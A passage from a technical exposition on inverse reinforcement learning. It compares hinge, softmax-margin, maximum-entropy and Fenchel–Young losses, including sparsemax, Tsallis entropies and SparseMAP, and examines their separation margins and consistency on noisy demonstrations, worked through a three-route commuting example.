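No constant factor can fix this, because the sum changes with $w$. Dividing by the sum would give a proper likelihood, but its negative logarithm is no longer the hinge loss and need not be convex. At $(1,\,3)$ the hinge loss on route A is zero, so there is no reason to change the weights. The normalised version gives A a probability of only 0.876, and training would keep raising the weights to increase that probability.

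The softmax-margin loss fails the same test, since its exponentials sum to 0.298 rather than 1 at $w=(0.5,\,2)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstrated path's probability under the cost-augmented distribution, but that distribution depends on which path the driver took, so the three numbers in the sum come from three different distributions.

Normalising the cost-free version has a more surprising result. Let $M(w)$ be the highest reward of any path. It does not depend on the demonstration, so it cancels:

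$$\frac{\exp\big(\beta[w\cdot\varphi(y^*)-M(w)]\big)}{\sum_y\exp\big(\beta[w\cdot\varphi(y)-M(w)]\big)}=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\varphi(y^*)\big)}{\sum_y\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\varphi(y)\big)}.$$

The right-hand side is maximum entropy IRL at temperature $1/\beta$. Choi and Kim write their likelihood with a proportionality sign, which omits the normalising factor. The first row of their table is a likelihood only if that factor is included, and it is then maximum entropy IRL with a Gaussian prior. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, a single trip on route A gives weights of $(0,\,0)$ without the factor and $(3.33,\,3.33)$ with it.

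A researcher can still maximise $\exp(-\text{loss})$ times a prior, which is regularised loss minimisation, but has no grounds for calling the result the most probable reward given the data. Changing $\beta$ does not connect the two rows either. In the first row it only changes the strength of the prior relative to the fit, and in the second, with a uniform prior, it does not move the maximum.

The framework is more useful for separating the effect of the prior from that of the fit. Choi and Kim tested this on simulated grids where moves fail 30% of the time. On a 24 × 24 grid with 144 weights, the distance from the learned weights to the true ones was 11.98 for maximum entropy IRL and 1.26 for maximum margin planning. Yet the margin method's policy fell short of the expert's value by 16.32, compared with 0.60 for maximum entropy. Giving maximum entropy IRL the Gaussian prior reduced its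 weight error to 1.22 and its shortfall to 0.44. The margin method's smaller weight error therefore came from its prior, and its worse policy came from the rest of the method. Choi and Kim attribute the poor policies to the small training set. Each set had only 500 observed actions, so the weight errors probably reflect the prior more than the data.

### Choices with unobserved shocks

Economists derive the likelihood from an assumption about the people making the choices. In a random utility model, each option has a reward $Q(a)$ plus a shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that the driver knows and the analyst does not, such as a errand on the way or a dislike of one junction that morning. The driver always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, then

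$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(Q(a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(a')/\sigma)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big]=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(a)}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The scale $\sigma$ corresponds to the temperature $T$, and the soft maximum is the hard maximum of the noisy rewards, averaged over the noise. With $w=(0.5,\,2)$ and $\sigma=1$, a driver with a separate shock for each route takes B on 35% of trips, each time because the shocks, which the analyst can't see, make B the better route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the same probabilities follow if the driver has no shocks but values randomness for its own sake. It describes this second interpretation as hard to justify for people, who have no obvious reason to care about the entropy of their own choices.

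Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, bring maximum causal entropy IRL and three economic estimators into one framework. Every method maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, using a policy that is a softmax of

$$Q^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\tilde\pi}\big[Q^{\tilde\pi}(s',a')-\log\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')\big].$$

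The methods differ only in $\tilde\pi$, the policy they assume the agent will follow after the current action. Maximum causal entropy IRL and John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm use the model's own policy, so they must solve the planning problem again whenever the weights change. Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability method estimates $\tilde\pi$ once, from how often people took each action. Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm starts from the same estimate, fits the reward, replaces $\tilde\pi$ with the fitted policy, and repeats.

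In the twenty trips, A was chosen sixteen times, B three times and C once. Of the 19 drivers who reached the junction, 16 took the free road, and Hotz and Miller's shortcut uses these frequencies to value the junction. Fitting the two choices then gives $w=(\log\tfrac{16}{3},\,\log 16)$, the same weights as the full likelihood. The two methods agree here because the features can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, and they give different estimates when the features can't.

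Maximum margin planning falls outside this framework, and Sanghvi and colleagues mention it only as related work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares maximum margin planning to moment inequality estimators, which search for rewards under which the observed behaviour does at least as well as the alternatives. Reducing the shocks to zero leads to hard planning but does not create a margin.

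Adding the cost to the driver's rewards would not help either. The cost of a route depends on which route the driver takes, so the rewards would depend on the choice they are meant to explain. This dependence is also why the exponentials of the hinge loss do not add up to one.

### Soft planning for a limited number of steps

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL is also a special case, in which $\tilde\pi$ always follows the best path. The logarithm of its choice probabilities is then zero, and $Q^{\tilde\pi}$ is the ordinary hard value. In this model, the current choice is noisy but all later choices are perfect.

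*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* connects maximum margin planning to maximum entropy IRL with a method called receding horizon inverse planning. The planner first computes hard values with a shortest-path search, then applies $H$ soft backups. The resulting policy makes $H$ random choices before it switches to the best path. The method is maximum entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited and Bayesian IRL when $H=1$. When $H=0$, it is maximum margin planning if the margin has already been added to the reward.

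The horizon is a scale, but it does not work like a temperature. At $w=(0.5,\,2)$ without a margin, the model gives the demonstrated route A a probability of 1 at $H=0$, 0.548 at $H=1$ and 0.574 from $H=2$ onwards. Even at $H=1$, every decision along the demonstrated route is as noisy as under maximum entropy IRL. The jump comes between $H=0$ and $H=1$, and the horizon has no intermediate values. The horizon doesn't control the margin either. Reducing $H$ to zero gives the perceptron's update unless the margin is added by hand. Neu and Szepesvári's framework has the same gap.

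### A game between a reward and a policy

The Google Maps paper also presents IRL as a game. One player chooses a policy and the other chooses reward weights that make the demonstrator look as much better than that policy as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{w}\ \big(w\cdot\varphi(y^*)-w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi]\big).$$

Every method uses the same payoff, then specifies a class of policies and any regularisers. Without regularisers, the game barely constrains the reward. In the three-route example, the policy player can match the driver by taking route A, which makes the payoff zero for any weights. Route A then forms an equilibrium with any weights that make it optimal, including $(0,\,0)$.

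*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses games of this kind to classify imitation methods and bound their performance. It distinguishes methods that match the demonstrator's rewards from methods that match action values, the total rewards expected after each action. Both IRL losses belong to the first group because their gradients compare total features.

A bound holds in that group because, if the true reward is in the class and no reward in the class puts the learner more than $\varepsilon$ behind the demonstrator, then the learner is at most $\varepsilon$ behind under the true reward. This guarantee concerns behaviour, so it also covers methods that learn very different rewards. But the reward player must be able to evaluate the features. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that the game can't be solved directly when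 the features depend on information the learner does not see.

To recover both IRL methods in full, we can add $T$ times the entropy and $c$ times the cost to the policy player's payoff, and penalise the reward player for large weights. With the sign reversed and the reward player minimising, the game becomes the saddle-point problem behind the dual of the softmax-margin family. Both IRL methods, and everything between them, are then settings of $T$ and $c$ in one game. Of the frameworks here, only this one supports the claim that the two families share an objective. It needs both the entropy and cost terms, because with entropy alone the limit $T \to 0$ gives the perceptron loss rather than the hinge loss.

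Barnes and colleagues leave the cost out of their general formula and absorb it into the reward when they derive maximum margin planning. This doesn't affect the calculation, because the demonstrated path has zero cost. But the cost differs between demonstrations and the reward player can't change it, so it fits more naturally as a separate term in the policy player's payoff.

Restricting the policy player to single paths has the same effect on the loss as setting $T=0$, because a single path has no entropy. Allowing mixtures in maximum margin planning does not change the loss, because some single path is always a best response. But the equilibrium may still require a mixture, as the hinge dual does on the three routes, even though maximum margin planning uses a hard planner.

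When actions have random outcomes, the policy player chooses among policies instead of arbitrary distributions over paths. The game then becomes the min-max objective, and the economists' likelihood matches that objective only on average.

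## Replacing Shannon entropy: Fenchel–Young losses

Lowering the temperature to zero turns the softmax-margin loss into the hinge loss. We can also get from one to the other by keeping the temperature fixed and replacing Shannon entropy with a different measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Some of these measures give the loss a margin even when the cost is zero.

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2020), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, give a recipe that turns any such measure into a loss. Let $\theta$ be the vector of path rewards, with one entry $\theta_y=w\cdot\varphi(y)$ for each path, and let $y^*$ also stand for the vector with a 1 for the demonstrated path and 0 for every other. Choose a regulariser $\Omega(p)$, a function that is low when the distribution $p$ spreads its probability widely. The Fenchel–Young loss is

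$$L_\Omega(\theta;y^*)=\Omega^*(\theta)+\Omega(y^*)-\theta\cdot y^*,\qquad \Omega^*(\theta)=\max_p\big[\theta\cdot p-\Omega(p)\big].$$

The first term, the convex conjugate of $\Omega$, is the highest regularised reward of any distribution over paths. The other two terms subtract the regularised reward of the demonstrated path. The maximum includes that path, so the loss is never negative. The loss is also convex in $w$, because the maximum is over functions that are affine in $\theta$. If a single distribution $\hat p$ attains the maximum, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[\varphi]-\varphi(y^*)$. Training with any of these losses therefore still moves the model's expected features towards the demonstrated ones, and $\Omega$ determines only the distribution used to compute that expectation.

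If $\Omega$ is minus $T$ times the Shannon entropy, the result is the log-likelihood loss. If $\Omega=0$, it is the perceptron loss. The quadratic regulariser $\Omega(p)=\tfrac T2\|p\|^2$ gives the sparsemax loss, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced for classifiers in 2016. At $T=1$ its prediction is

$$\hat p(y)=\max(\theta_y-\tau,\,0),$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the probabilities add up to one. Any path whose reward is below $\tau$ has a probability of exactly zero. For the three commuting routes at $w=(0.5,\,2)$, the threshold is 1.75, and A, B and C have probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The softmax gave C 0.078.

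We include the cost by subtracting $c$ times the expected cost from $\Omega$. Since the demonstrated path has cost zero, this has the same effect as adding $c\,\Delta(y,y^*)$ to each path's reward. The table gives the six resulting losses at $w=(0.5,\,2)$ and $T=1$.

| Regulariser | Without the cost | With the cost, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minus Shannon entropy | Log-likelihood, 0.555 | Softmax-margin, 1.680 |
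| Quadratic | Sparsemax, 0.0625 | Cost-augmented sparsemax, 1.0625 |
| None | Perceptron, 0 | Structured hinge, 1 |

The three rows belong to a continuous family based on the Tsallis entropies,

$$H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-\sum_y p(y)^\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

This becomes Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, gives the sparsemax loss at $\alpha=2$, and vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Raising $\alpha$ therefore leads to the same limit as lowering $T$. As before, that limit is the hinge loss only if the cost is included.

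The number of paths matters much less when $H_\alpha$ replaces Shannon entropy. For $\alpha>1$, $H_\alpha$ is at most $1/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, so the cost-augmented loss exceeds the hinge loss by at most $T/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$. For sparsemax, this bound is $T/2$ for any number of paths, whereas for softmax-margin it was $34.7\,T$ with $2^{50}$ paths.

### The separation margin

Blondel and colleagues say that a loss has a separation margin if it is exactly zero whenever the correct answer leads every alternative by some finite amount $m$. The margin is the smallest such $m$. With two options, a cost of 1 for the wrong one and $T=1$, the losses depend only on the lead $s$ of the correct option:

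| Loss | Formula for $s\ge0$ | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (log-likelihood) | $\log(1+e^{-s})$ | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| Tsallis, $\alpha=1.5$ | No short formula | 0.391 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | $\tfrac14(1-s)^2$ up to $s=1$, then 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-s)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes from the slope of the entropy where a probability reaches zero. Suppose all the probability is on the correct option, which leads by $s$, and we move a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the other. The expected reward falls by $\varepsilon s$. The quadratic regulariser rises by $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$, which is too little to offset that fall once $s$ is at least 1, so all the probability stays on the correct option and the loss is zero. Shannon entropy rises by roughly $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which exceeds $\varepsilon s$ for any finite lead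 if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Moving some probability therefore always increases the sum of reward and entropy, so the loss is always positive.

For Tsallis entropies with $\alpha>1$, the margin is $T/(\alpha-1)$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls to 1. The demonstrated path must lead every alternative by this same amount, however much they differ. Adding the cost raises the required lead over path $y$ to $c\,\Delta(y,y^*)+T/(\alpha-1)$.

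This changes what happens when the regulariser on the weights becomes weak. At a fixed temperature, softmax-margin training on the three routes lost the cost-scaled margins, and its direction drifted towards $(1,\,1)$. For cost-augmented sparsemax with small $\lambda$, the condition for a minimum is

$$w_1=c+T\,(p_A-\lambda w_1),\qquad w_2=3c+T\,(p_A-\lambda w_2),$$

where $p_A$ is the cost-augmented probability of route A. These equations have no logarithm of $\lambda$ to grow without bound. With $c=1$, the weights tend to $(1+T,\,3+T)$ as $\lambda$ vanishes, and to $(1,\,3)$ if $T$ then goes to zero. Taking the limits in the other order, or together, also gives $(1,\,3)$. The conflict between the two limits was therefore a property of Shannon entropy, whose loss never reaches zero.

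If a loss has a separation margin, every lead beyond that margin gives a predicted probability of 1, so the probabilities no longer determine the differences in reward. Blondel and colleagues conclude that no such loss can be a proper composite loss, which combines a scoring rule for probabilities with an invertible map from scores to probabilities. This is a more general form of the problem with reading the exponential of minus the hinge loss as a likelihood.

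### Other entropies in reward learning

Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a strongly convex regulariser to the policy in each state, where maximum causal entropy IRL uses Shannon entropy. They give a reward that makes a known expert policy $\pi_E$ optimal. For the quadratic regulariser with $T=1$, it is

$$r(s,a)=\pi_E(a\mid s)-\tfrac12\sum_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)^2.$$

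The corresponding reward under Shannon entropy is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. One test expert chooses among four actions with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The Shannon reward for the first two actions is minus infinity, whereas the quadratic formula gives −0.278, −0.278, 0.056 and 0.389 for the four actions. Any lower reward for the two unused actions would produce the same policy, so the expert's behaviour puts only an upper limit on their rewards. In the experiment, a network built around the formula recovered its rewards for the unused actions, but an unstructured neural network failed to because it was trained on almost no samples of them.

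Jeon and colleagues also trained simulated robots from 100 demonstrations with Tsallis indices of 1, 1.5 and 2. All three matched the expert's score on three of the four robots, and none did on the fourth within two million steps. An index of 2 usually brought the policy closest to the expert's, and an index of 1, which is Shannon entropy, usually left it furthest away. However, new agents trained on the learned rewards did not closely match the expert's policy. The results therefore support sparser entropies more for imitation than for recovering a reward. They also do not test the hinge, since the method has no cost term. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the index as a way to move continuously from dense to sparse policies. At the sparse extreme the policy is greedy, as it is in the perceptron.

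Later theory has mostly stayed with entropies that have no margin. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers Shannon entropy and relative entropy, which lets an analyst include prior knowledge of the expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the Tsallis entropy with index ½. Like Shannon entropy, it has infinite slope at zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose extending their statistical theory to other regularisers as a next step.

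Economists face the same choice of entropy in perturbed utility models, in which a person picks a probability distribution over options to maximise expected reward minus a convex penalty. Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, explain why maximum likelihood suits these models poorly. The likelihood may not be concave, and the negative log-likelihood becomes infinite if the data include a single choice to which the model gives probability zero. At $w=(0.5,\,2)$, the sparsemax model gives route C probability zero, so one observed trip on C would make its negative log-likelihood infinite, while the Fenchel–Young loss for that trip is 2.06.

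The learned reward still depends on the penalty. On the twenty trips split 16, 3 and 1 between A, B and C, the sparsemax loss reproduces the frequencies exactly, as the likelihood does. But at $T=1$ it does so with weights of $(0.65,\,0.75)$ instead of $(1.67,\,2.77)$, which changes the estimate of how much more the driver cares about main roads than about tolls. Lin and colleagues therefore also learn the penalty from the data. On Swissmetro, a Swiss travel survey, the squared error of the predicted probabilities on unseen respondents was significantly lower with this method than with the standard logit model.

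### Regularising segments instead of routes

Soft planning can use dynamic programming because the exponential makes a route's weight the product of its segments' weights. Sparsemax compares the reward of each whole route with a threshold, so the same dynamic program does not work. Blondel and colleagues note that the exact solution may involve a huge number of structures (here, routes). They suggest restricting it to the $k$ best, or regularising the average structure instead.

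On a road network, the second option represents a route by a vector with a 1 for each segment the route uses. It represents a mixture of routes by the vector $\mu$ of each segment's expected use. The regulariser is $\tfrac T2\|\mu\|^2$. Vlad Niculae and colleagues named the resulting method SparseMAP in 2018. A solver can minimise the SparseMAP loss by running a shortest-path search repeatedly, so it needs no soft planner.

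SparseMAP also has a margin that scales with the difference between routes. Let $\theta$ now hold the reward of each segment. The prediction is exactly $y^*$ when moving from $y^*$ towards any other route $y$ does not increase the regularised reward, which requires

$$\theta\cdot(y^*-y)\ \ge\ T\,y^*\!\cdot(y^*-y).$$

The right-hand side is $T$ times the number of the driver's segments that are not in $y$. That number is the overlap cost in Neu and Szepesvári's version of maximum margin planning. At $T=1$, the driver's route A must lead B by 1 and C by 2, although no cost function appears in the loss. Blondel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for outputs of equal length, and the inequality extends it to routes with different numbers of segments.

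Another way to smooth the loss is to add random noise, like the economists' shocks, to the segment rewards. *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) uses this method to train on routes, and *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025) uses it for policies that choose among combinatorial actions. This method also needs only a hard planner, which finds the best route for each draw of the noise. Gaussian noise gives no margin, because a large enough draw can always make another route best.

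### Inverse optimisation

Inverse optimisation is the problem of recovering an objective from decisions made by optimising it. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) shows that the suboptimality (perceptron) loss is a Fenchel–Young loss whose regulariser is zero for feasible decisions and infinite for all others. The one-line proof establishes that the loss is convex and non-negative without assuming, as an earlier proof did, that the observed decisions were optimal.

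Researchers usually exclude the zero reward, for example by requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1. Sakaue and colleagues study a learner who updates the weights after each decision. They add the suboptimality loss to the true reward lost by following the learner's recommendation. Over $N$ decisions, this total grows at most like $\sqrt N$. If the best option always beats the others by a fixed gap $\Delta$ and the agent always chooses it, the total stays below a constant proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. The plain suboptimality loss remains in use because it is tractable, as in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026).

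Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, add a strongly convex regulariser to handle noisy decisions. They assume each observation is the best decision plus noise with mean zero, so it may not even be feasible. Their coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the regulariser on decisions, which makes it a temperature in the notation used here. Write $x(w)$ for the best decision under weights $w$, $x_T(w)$ for the regularised one, and $\bar w$ for the true weights. Their guarantee is

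$$\mathbb{E}\|x(w)-x(\bar w)\|^2\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}\|x_T(w)-x(w)\|^2+\frac4T\big[R_T(w)-\min R_T\big],$$

where $R_T$ is the expected Fenchel–Young loss. Lowering $T$ shrinks the first term but magnifies any error in minimising the loss. The version for a restricted set of weights assumes that the regularised model can reproduce the average decision in every context, which Li and colleagues concede could be a strong assumption. They bound the first term only when the feasible decisions form a ball, where it vanishes completely below a certain temperature. (They also bound the reward lost through wrong decisions, but the printed bound lacks a square root.)

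In the experiments, $T$ is 0.1 and the regulariser is quadratic. The first synthetic problem has noisy decisions and 1,000 observations. The error in the weights was 4.56 with the suboptimality loss and 0.38 with the regularised loss, and the squared error in decisions fell from 1.60 to 1.33. In the second problem, both losses led to perfect decisions, but the suboptimality loss gave weights near zero. Its weight error was 5.50, against 2.19 for the regularised loss. The best decision in that problem depends only on the signs of the weights, so more data could not determine their sizes.

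The third test used travel times between 45 districts of Los Angeles. The researchers computed the shortest path for each set of recorded times, then learned to predict it from 12 variables such as wind speed and visibility. With two years of data, the results on held-out cases were:

| Method | Squared decision error | Extra travel time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised suboptimality loss | 1.89 | 0.84% | 11 s |
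| Suboptimality loss | 7.17 | 30.41% | 256 s |
| Maximum optimality margin | 4.64 | 3.26% | 1,218 s |

The last method requires a margin in the optimality conditions of a linear program, so it is closer to the hinge loss than the suboptimality loss is. Smoothing is only part of the difference between the first two rows. On paths, the quadratic regulariser is the one used in SparseMAP, so the loss in the first row also requires a lead of 0.1 for every segment of the observed path that another path omits. The experiment does not include a hinge loss with an explicit cost, which would show how much of the gain comes from the margin alone.

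### An entropy defined by the cost

The cost can also determine the entropy itself. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021), Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang set up a game in which a learner chooses a policy to minimise the worst case of a given loss. An adversary plays the demonstrator and tries to maximise that loss, but must match the demonstrated features.

In this game, the adversary maximises a generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss that any learner can achieve against the adversary's distribution. If the loss is the negative log-probability that the learner gives to the demonstrator's path, this is Shannon entropy, and the game reduces to maximum entropy IRL. If the loss is the task cost, the entropy is

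$$H_\Delta(p)=\min_{y'}\sum_y p(y)\,\Delta(y,y').$$

It is high when no single path $y'$ is a good stand-in for all the paths the demonstrator might take. Using $-H_\Delta$ as the regulariser gives a Fenchel–Young loss,

$$\max_p\big[w\cdot(\mathbb{E}_p[\varphi]-\varphi(y^*))+H_\Delta(p)\big].$$

The hinge loss has the same form, with $\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta(y,y^*)]$ in place of $H_\Delta(p)$. The hinge loss measures the cost from the demonstrated path $y^*$, whereas the robust loss measures it from the learner's best reply. The learner could reply with $y^*$, so the robust loss is never larger than the hinge loss. With the segment costs from the earlier table of Bayesian likelihoods, the hinge loss at $w=(0.5,\,2)$ is 1 and the robust loss is 0.5. At this $w$, the adversary takes each route a third of the time, and the learner takes A two thirds of the time and B and C a sixth each.

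Both losses are zero exactly when the weights give the demonstrated path a lead of at least $\Delta(y,y^*)$ over every other path. They therefore yield the same reward when the demonstrations are separable and the penalty goes to zero. They can differ when demonstrations conflict, because the hinge loss measures $\Delta$ from each trip separately, while the robust learner looks for one response to the whole distribution.

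An earlier version of the game listed deterministic policies, whose number grows exponentially. Bashiri and colleagues use visit counts instead, which works when the cost adds up over states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, this replaces $4^{5000}$ variables with 20,000. On their largest grid, training took 881 seconds instead of 4,970. A cost equal to the distance between grid positions led to fewer wrong actions than one that penalised all mismatches equally.

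Another experiment compared the robust method with maximum margin planning on a simulated highway, using demonstrations drawn from a maximum entropy policy. Maximum margin planning got worse as demonstrations were added, while the robust method performed well. But the robust method's cost was random in this test, so its advantage did not come from a cost suited to driving. The comparison also left out maximum entropy IRL, whose assumptions fitted the demonstrations exactly.

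## What each loss learns from noisy demonstrations

Drivers often choose different routes in the same situation, and more data averages out this noise only if the loss converges to something useful. To see what each loss converges to, suppose there are unlimited trips between the same two points, no regulariser, and a separate, freely adjustable reward $\theta_y$ for each route.

With two routes, let $p$ be the share of drivers who take A and $s$ the lead of A's reward over B's. The likelihood loss reaches its minimum when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares, which gives $s=T\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With a cost of $c$ for the wrong route, the expected hinge loss is

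$$p\,\max(0,\,c-s)+(1-p)\max(0,\,c+s).$$

Its slope is $1-2p$ for leads between $-c$ and $c$, and $1-p$ above $c$. So if most but not all drivers take A, the minimum is at $s=c$, however large the majority. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, give the same result for the ordinary support vector machine. They add that any lead from $-c$ to $c$ is optimal when drivers split evenly, and any lead of at least $c$ is optimal when they all take A.

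The table shows A's lead for two different splits, with $c=1$.

| Loss | 70/30 | 99/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, $T=1$ | 0.847 | 4.595 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=1$ | 1.431 | 5.586 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=0.1$ | 1.029 | 1.458 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |

All the losses favour the more popular route, but the size of the majority affects its lead differently under each. The likelihood gives a lead of $0.847\,T$ at $p=0.7$ and $4.595\,T$ at $p=0.99$, while the hinge gives $c$ at both. At low temperature, the softmax-margin lead is close to $c+T\log\frac{2p-1}{1-p}$, so the size of the majority affects only a term that goes to zero as $T$ does.

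### Three routes without a majority

A loss is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data gives the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Suppose 40% of drivers take route A, 30% take B and 30% take C, and every wrong prediction costs 1. The best prediction is A, which is wrong for 60% of drivers.

The hinge loss does not find it. If all three rewards are equal, every trip has a loss of 1. Giving A a lead of $m\le1$ over the other two lowers the loss to $1-m$ on 40% of trips and raises it to $1+m$ on 60%, for an average of

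$$0.4\,(1-m)+0.6\,(1+m)=1+0.2\,m.$$

When every route has less than half the trips, equal rewards are the only minimiser. Suppose the route with the highest reward has a share $p$ of the trips and leads the runner-up by $m$. The loss is at least $1-m$ on trips that use this route and at least $1+m$ on all others, so the average is at least $1+(1-2p)m$. Since $p$ is less than half, this exceeds 1, the loss under equal rewards, for any positive lead. If several routes tie for the highest reward, any route below them adds to the loss.

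When more than half of the demonstrations follow one route, minimizing the hinge loss gives that route a reward 1 higher than the others, which all tie. On a 60/30/10 split, the learned rewards therefore identify the most popular route but don't distinguish the second from the third.

The hinge dual explains why one half is the threshold. According to Nowak-Vila and colleagues, the lowest expected hinge loss equals the highest average cost from pairing the trips with each other. On the 40/30/30 split, every trip can have a partner that took a different route, so the average cost is 1. If 70% of trips use one route, their mismatched partners can only come from the other 30%. At most 60% of trips then have a mismatched partner, so the lowest loss is 0.6.

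This failure was already known from ordinary classification. In *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, Tewari and Bartlett (2007) describe it geometrically by plotting the losses for the three possible demonstrations as a point in space. The hinge has a corner at (1, 1, 1), and that corner minimizes the expected loss for every split in which no option exceeds one half. The splits 40/30/30 and 30/40/30 therefore give the same rewards, so no prediction rule that uses only the rewards can be right for both. They also prove that replacing the hinge on each lead with a smooth function doesn't help as long as the maximum over alternatives stays hard. This result covers the squared slack that Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments.

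Equal rewards are the right answer to a different problem, where the model may abstain for half the penalty of an error. The lowest expected penalty in that problem is $\min(\tfrac12,\,1-p)$, where $p$ is the largest share, and this is half the lowest expected hinge loss. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) finds the same pattern for another convex loss, which is inconsistent when the model must make all of several yes-or-no predictions but consistent when it may skip some.

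### The minimiser at every positive temperature

Softening the maximum removes the corner. Let $u_i$ be the normalised $\exp(\theta_i/T)$, which is the probability the trained model gives route $i$ in prediction, and let $k=\exp(c/T)$. When the driver takes route $i$, the cost multiplies every other route's term by $k$. The cost-augmented distribution is then

$$q_i(i)=\frac{u_i}{D_i},\qquad q_i(j)=\frac{k\,u_j}{D_i}\ \ (j\ne i),\qquad D_i=k-(k-1)u_i.$$

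At the minimum, the average of these distributions over all trips must equal the observed shares $p_j$:

$$p_j=\sum_i p_i\,q_i(j)=u_j\sum_i\frac{k\,p_i}{D_i}-\frac{(k-1)\,p_j\,u_j}{D_j}.$$

Moving the last term to the left makes the left side $k\,p_j/D_j$. The remaining sum over $i$ is the same for every route, so

$$p_j\ \propto\ u_j\,\big(k-(k-1)\,u_j\big).$$

With $k=1$ this is the likelihood's result, $p=u$. For two routes $a$ and $b$, the difference between the right-hand sides is

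$$(u_a-u_b)\,\big(k-(k-1)(u_a+u_b)\big).$$

The second factor is at least 1 because $u_a+u_b$ is at most 1. A more popular route therefore gets a higher reward at every positive temperature and for any number of routes.

On the 40/30/30 split, the formula becomes a quadratic equation for A's probability, $2(k-1)u^2-(3k+2)u+(k+1)=0$. With $c=1$ it gives:

| Loss | A's lead in reward | A's predicted probability |
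|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, $T=1$ | 0.288 | 0.400 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=1$ | 0.404 | 0.428 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=0.1$ | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| Hinge | 0 | |

As $T$ goes to zero, A's lead approaches $T\log2$, so it vanishes in reward units but not relative to the temperature. The rewards rank A correctly at every positive $T$, but they converge to the hinge loss's minimiser, where A has no lead.

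The formula also shows where the majority condition comes from. For large $k$ it becomes $p_j\propto u_j(1-u_j)$. For every route $j$ other than the first, $1-u_j$ is at least $u_1$, so the sum of $u_j(1-u_j)$ over those routes is at least $u_1(1-u_1)$. The limiting formula therefore can't give the first route a share above one half. If the route's actual share is above one half, $u_1$ must approach 1 as the temperature falls, and the route's lead tends to $c$ instead of zero.

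At low temperature, a correct ranking can be hard to find in practice because it lowers the expected loss only slightly. When $T=0.1$, the expected loss is 1.0693 with equal rewards and 1.0659 with the best rewards. An optimiser that stops within 0.0034 of the minimum, or a modest penalty on the weights, could leave the routes nearly tied.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

The correct ranking at positive temperatures depends on the cost being uniform. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2023) that softmax-margin is inconsistent when the cost can take any form. Their counterexample assigns a nonzero cost to a correct prediction. Route costs normally assign zero cost to correct predictions, but softmax-margin can fail in that case too.

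Suppose drivers choose among three parallel streets, spaced one block apart, and the cost of a prediction is the number of blocks between the predicted street and the one the driver took. If 40% take the north street, 20% the middle and 40% the south, predicting the middle street has the lowest expected cost, 0.8 against 1.0 for either of the others, even though the fewest drivers take it.

In the example with three commuting routes, let the cost between two routes be the number of segments that belong to only one of them. The cost is 2 between A and B, and 5 between C and either A or B. If 26% of drivers take A, 26% take B and 48% take C, route C is the most popular and also has the lowest expected cost, 2.6 against 2.92. The table gives the best prediction's lead over the other two in each example, so a negative number means the loss ranks the best route last.

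| Loss ($c=1$) | Middle street | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, $T=1$ | −0.693 | 0.613 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=1$ | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Softmax-margin, $T=0.1$ | 0.873 | −2.752 |
| Hinge | 1 | −3 |

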